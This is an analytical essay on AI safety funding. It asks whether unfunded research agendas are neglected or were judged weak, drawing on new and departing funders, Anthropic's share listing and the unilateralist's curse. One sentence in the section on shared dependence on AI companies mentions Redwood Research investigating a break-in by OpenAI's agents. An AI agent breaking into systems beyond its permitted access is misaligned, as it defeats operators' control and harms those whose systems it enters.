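SFF could test for an unequal bar more carefully than Todd could. It already has each recommender's estimates of what the last dollar to every applicant would achieve. It could ask them to value a sample of Coefficient's smallest and most marginal recent grants on the same scale, preferably without telling them who funded each grant. SFF published another list of further opportunities after its 2025 round, so it could repeat the comparison every year to see whether the gap is closing.

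## What happens when funders enter or leave

The entry test uses a new funder's decision as evidence of why an agenda previously went unfunded. If an independent and competent newcomer examines the agenda and supports it, structural neglect becomes a more likely explanation for the earlier lack of money. If several such funders examine it and decline, the original judgment looks sounder.

### How much one newcomer's decision can show

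In the earlier example, one refusal lowered the chance that an agenda was good from 30 percent to 16 percent. Suppose a second funder, equally accurate and fully independent, then examines the same agenda. A grant would raise the chance to 53 percent, and a second refusal would lower it to 8 percent.

But outsiders usually hear about grants and not about refusals. If five newcomers examined the agenda and an outsider knows only that at least one of them supported it, the chance is about 32 percent. The chance depends on how many funders examined the agenda, and few funders publish which agendas they have examined.

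When a new funder supports a previously unfunded agenda, the grant is better evidence that the agenda went unfunded because there were few funders than that the work is good. It shows that one more funder was willing to pay for the work, even if that funder later turns out to have been wrong about it.

Newcomers also tend to bring new money, whereas structural neglect concerns how more funders would spend the same total. A newcomer might support an agenda only because others have already paid for everything it prefers. In that case, the agenda lacked money mainly because the whole field did. The test is stronger if the newcomer funds something existing funders left out instead of work they support that still needs money.

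### The FTX Future Fund

The largest entry before 2026 was the FTX Future Fund, which lasted nine months. It gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund opened in February 2022 and hoped to give between $100 million and $1 billion that year. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, in AI safety, biosecurity and other areas.

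The fund chose its grants in three ways. An open call drew more than 1,700 applications and led to 69 grants, worth about $26 million. Outside "regrantors", who had their own budgets, made 168 grants worth about $31 million. The fund's staff made only 25 grants, but these were worth about $73 million, more than half the total.

The regrantors were probably the most independent of the three. Nick Beckstead, who ran the Future Fund, had come from Open Philanthropy and was one of the three people whose opinions shaped its 2016 judgment of agent foundations. So if the Future Fund's staff passed over an agenda in 2022, that was not necessarily a second, independent judgment against it.

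In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt, and the fund's staff resigned. Some grantees never received money they had planned on, and the bankruptcy estate sought to recover money from others. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to return almost $27 million.

The collapse also made later refusals harder to interpret. People had left jobs to start AI safety projects while money was plentiful, and many were still looking for support after it had gone. If 100 projects share $100 million, and a second funder with another $100 million attracts 100 more, its departure leaves 200 projects competing for the original $100 million. Half now fall below the bar, although nobody has changed their mind about them. Open Philanthropy raised its bar after the collapse, but it also funded some of the projects that had lost their funder. Those projects have the best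 evidence in their favour, since two funders had chosen to pay for them.

### A small fund that moved early

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund comes closer to a clean test. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, founded it in 2023, and it was funding some technical research before Open Philanthropy expanded its technical grants in 2025.

Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act, so the newcomer had seen something the main funder missed, or had at least acted on it sooner. Coefficient didn't say which projects it meant, so the admission applies to technical research in general and doesn't show that any particular agenda deserved funding.

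A new funder can reveal a funding gap but be too small to fill it. Manifund's estimates of the fund's 2025 giving range from $10 million to $15 million. Even if the fund gave $15 million, all of it to technical research, that was less than a tenth of the $157 million Coefficient spent on such research that year.

Coefficient also refers donors to the fund and to Longview. A referred donor still adds an independent judgment, because the fund picks its own grants.

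### Government money for alignment theory

The UK AI Security Institute differs more from the existing funders because it is part of a government. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and partners who joined later raised the total to £27 million. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then considered the full proposals, and 60 won awards.

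So only about 40 proposals were rejected after a full expert review. The other 700 or so were rejected earlier, when staff assessed relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team, so those rejections are weaker evidence about the ideas.

UK AISI gives no figure for the share going to theory. It names mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the fields it funded, and describes three projects:

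- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues will apply the economics of rules, incentives and information to the control of AI systems. They will also study what a system should remember or forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are developing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, and will test it at scale.
- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

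The economics project is mostly theory, the Stanford project combines theory with experiments, and LawZero is building something. If the other 57 are at all similar, theory gets a substantial part of the money. AI safety grantmakers may also never have thought to approach the people behind these projects. An economist probably found it more natural to apply to a government programme with academic reviewers than to a philanthropic fund with ties to effective altruism.

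This makes structural neglect more plausible for alignment theory, broadly defined. It is weaker evidence about agent foundations, because none of the three projects closely resembles that work. Open Philanthropy also invited several kinds of theory in its 2025 call, so the two funders may disagree less than the awards suggest.

We also shouldn't count the Alignment Project and Resolution as two independent judgments in favor of theory, because some of Resolution's founders came from the institute's alignment team. Their confidence in theory may partly explain both, though Coefficient still had to be persuaded to fund Resolution.

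AI companies paid for part of the programme. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners. OpenAI argued in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that companies should do the research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders explore conceptual ideas that may not fit any company's plans. It particularly wanted "uncorrelated" work that would still matter if today's methods stopped improving. It also said its money didn't influence the selection, which began before OpenAI joined.

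### Whether the researchers exist

Multi-agent safety ranked high in the IAPS survey of researchers but had few people working on it. More money would help only if good researchers came forward, and a call for proposals in 2026 should show whether they do.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* is a joint funding call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and ARIA, a British government research agency. It concerns large networks of AI agents that work for different people or companies. Such agents could collude or destabilise one another even if each is safe alone. Grants last one or two years and come in two tiers, one of up to $300,000 and one of $300,000 to $1 million. Applications closed on 8 August, and decisions are due in the autumn.

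One criterion required applicants to show that some failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves. The partners were therefore looking for neglected work within the area.

The call is an imperfect test of funder entry, though, because the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind already funded multi-agent research, and three of the partners wrote the papers that inspired the call. Their support shows that existing backers want to expand the area, which was already clear. The quality of the applications will be more informative. If the partners received many strong proposals from people new to the area, a lack of money had probably been holding it back. If they struggled to spend their budget, the area was short of researchers, and more funders wouldn't have helped much at first.

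### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation could be one of the largest funders in AI safety this year, but only part of its AI spending would count as AI safety in the sense used here. Wojciech Zaremba reported in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. If the four areas received equal shares, model safety would get about $33 million.

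OpenAI says the money for model safety will support independent testing, better industry standards and basic research on preventing or detecting problems. Coefficient and others already fund all three. The Foundation may make those areas much larger without giving us any evidence about the agendas that other funders left out.

The foundation isn't very independent of OpenAI. It owns a large stake in the company, and Zaremba, who leads the programme, is one of the company's co-founders. These ties may not matter on some questions. The foundation could judge an interpretability proposal well, for example. But if it declined to fund a campaign to stop the development of more powerful models, we would learn almost nothing about the campaign's merits.

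### Anthropic's shareholders

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 may eventually create far more donors than any other event in the field's history. The figures in the table come from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), converted where necessary to the offer price of $83 a share.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | When it could start to move | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70B | No timetable | The company |
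| Shares pledged by employees, with the company's match | $66B | Mostly spring 2027 | Largely the employees |
| The seven founders' pledges of 80 percent of their shares | $112B | From spring 2027, most of it later | The founders |

These values change with the share price. By 4 December the shares were about 45 percent above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), so the first two rows together would be worth nearly $200 billion. The founders' pledges are the least certain because they are voluntary and revocable, according to Anthropic's filing, and the founders haven't settled on amounts or recipients.

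Very little of this money is committed to AI safety so far. Anthropic explains in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it will keep its safety and interpretability research in-house. The fund might instead make large gifts to traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and the company's example of a problem to address is AI's effect on jobs. Anthropic's recent gifts are similar and include $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits, $200 million for work on the labour market and $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits. It has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which advocates AI safeguards, but the new fund can't use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving.

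Other causes are competing for the employees' money, and *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes global poverty and animal welfare charities that are preparing for it. Even so, if employees gave AI safety 1 percent of their $66 billion in one year, the field would receive $660 million, more than the $566 million that all the tabulated funders gave in 2025. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring, so the listing can't yet be used to tell whether new donors would fund agendas that current funders don't.

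When the money does move, outsiders will have to ask how many independent judges it adds. About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in the donation programme. If the errors in their judgments had a correlation of 0.3, together they would count as at most 3.3 independent judges by the formula used earlier.

A high correlation is plausible. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* warned in March 2026 that many of the nonprofits meant to scrutinise AI companies share a worldview with Anthropic's staff, and that donations could make this worldview more dominant. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, also expected employees who wanted advice to turn to Coefficient, Longview and Astralis. Berger has said he doesn't expect Coefficient to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role" in the new philanthropy, but busy donors still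 have good reason to use the advisers with the longest records.

For agent foundations, some potential funders are also past evaluators. Two of the four technical advisers who helped Open Philanthropy assess MIRI in 2016, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, went on to co-found Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, one of the staff behind that assessment, now works there. If these three decline to fund the agenda, outsiders shouldn't count their refusals as new judgments. Their support would be strong evidence for the agenda, because it would mean people who had studied the question had changed their minds.

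Funders' ties to AI companies make some other refusals almost worthless as evidence. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing, calling for a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. One of them was a former Anthropic researcher who had resigned over safety. Most shareholders in an AI company would lose money if such a ban passed. According to Transformer, groups like PauseAI and MIRI were unlikely to get much from these shareholders. If that is right, the new money will widen the funding gap between research that AI companies welcome and advocacy against them, whatever the merits of either.

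Some groups will turn the money down. METR, which tests AI models, takes no donations from AI companies or their executives, and has declined other gifts to protect its impartiality. An outsider who saw no Anthropic money in METR's accounts might wrongly conclude that Anthropic's employees had a low opinion of METR.

Old and new money also depend on some of the same companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, although he and Tuna moved that stake into a nonprofit last year. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. Redwood Research, for instance, helped investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents while relying on a grant from Coefficient. If AI shares crashed, agendas would lose money for reasons unrelated to the agendas' merit.

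### When the most optimistic funder decides

Having more funders also gives a harmful project more chances to find one who overrates it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this problem can arise in any group whose members can each take an action that affects everyone, even if all of them mean well.

Suppose a project would do 1 unit of harm. Each funder's estimate of its value equals the true value plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and a funder pays if its estimate is above zero. A single funder would support this project 16 percent of the time. The table compares that chance with the chance when there are five independent funders, and with the chances for a project that would do 1 unit of good.

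| Rule | Harmful project gets money | Useful project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One funder decides | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five can fund it | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| At least two of five must agree | 18% | 99.7% |

With five funders who act alone, the useful project almost always gets money, but the harmful one gets it more than half the time. Requiring two funders to agree removes nearly all of the added danger and barely reduces the useful project's chance of funding. The reduction would be larger for work that few experts appreciate. If each funder had only a 20 percent chance of recognising a valuable project, the project would get money 67 percent of the time if it needed one supporter and 26 percent of the time if it needed two.

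Lewars replies that the unilateralist's curse is a good argument against having hundreds of independent funders, but not for having just one. He expects fewer than fifteen large new funders to emerge. He also notes that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend sharing information and deferring to the group, rather than giving the decision to a single person or body. A lone funder can also overrate a harmful project, and it has no peer to talk it out of the grant.

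His reply depends on funders consulting one another. If fifteen funders never did, the harmful project in this example would get money 93 percent of the time. But if they consult too much, the field loses some of the independent judgment it hoped to gain. They could limit this by warning one another about specific dangers, such as a research result that would help people misuse AI, without revealing whether they plan to make the grant.

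The curse also affects how to interpret the entry test. When one newcomer out of fifteen supports an agenda, it may have found work that the others neglected or made the largest mistake. For most technical research, a mistake mostly just wastes money. For work that could cause harm, an outsider should want to know why the other fourteen declined.

### The exit from nuclear security

When a funder leaves, outsiders can see whether anyone else values the work enough to replace its funding. The MacArthur Foundation was the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security until it withdrew in 2020. Total philanthropic funding for the field fell from about $50 million a year to about $30 million.

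Two possible replacements appeared, but the funding gap stayed mostly open. The FTX Future Fund planned to give about $10 million a year, which would have filled half of it. Longview hired two specialists to make nuclear grants, but after FTX collapsed they had only around $500,000 to give away in 2023, or 2.5 percent of what the field had lost. Open Philanthropy had raised its bar for grants and was concentrating on AI and biosecurity, so it didn't make up the difference.

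This case combines structural neglect with a negative judgment. Two funders wanted to support nuclear security but lost the means to do so, while Open Philanthropy, the one funder that still had the means, preferred other causes. It may have been right, since it had to compare nuclear security with AI safety and not only with doing nothing.

MacArthur's reasons for leaving are also easy to misread. In its last years in the field, it had bet heavily on reducing the world's reliance on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials used in nuclear weapons. An outside evaluation found no clear path from that strategy to its long-term goals. Some people took this as a verdict on nuclear security as a whole, though the evaluators had explicitly warned against doing so. According to one commentator familiar with the history, the foundation left mainly because of internal politics and changing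 priorities. Other funders who treated its exit as an expert judgment on the field would have been copying a decision made partly for other reasons.

### After a leading scientist dies

Some people hoped that MacArthur's departure would make room for new ideas in nuclear security. Research on scientists offers some support for the general idea. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied what happens to a research area when its most prominent figure dies in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019).

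The study covered 12,935 elite life scientists, 452 of whom died while still active in research. It used an algorithm that finds related medical papers to map the small subfields each scientist had worked in. It then compared how the number of papers in those subfields changed after the death with how it changed in similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive. Because these deaths had little to do with how promising the research was, the comparison gives a fairly clean estimate of the effect of losing a leader.

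After a scientist's death, papers by their former collaborators fell by about a fifth, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent on average. Much of the new work came from people outside the subfield, who drew on different earlier research, and it was disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

Few of the scientists who died had been editing journals or sitting on grant panels, so they can't have directly blocked many outsiders. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader in the leader's own area. They also entered less often where the leader's collaborators still had influence over journals or grants. In AI safety, a dominant funder could likewise deter researchers from submitting proposals, without having to reject them. Its influence could outlast a change of leadership if the same network of advisers remained.

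A scientist's death differs from a funder's exit because it leaves the field's funders in place. When a leading scientist died, the US National Institutes of Health and other funders could still support newcomers. When MacArthur left nuclear security, the field lost about 40 percent of its philanthropic money, so newcomers had less funding available. Funders also choose to leave, sometimes because they think the work is poor. And the average effect across hundreds of life-science subfields doesn't show how large the effect would be in one small field with one dominant adviser.

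A closer parallel would be a donor who keeps giving the same amount but lets different people decide where it goes. Moskovitz's giving through SFF comes close. If SFF's evaluators spend his money on agendas that Coefficient examined and left out, a difference in wealth can't explain why the two chose differently. Part of the reason could still be who applied, and SFF's habit of looking for groups that other funders have missed.
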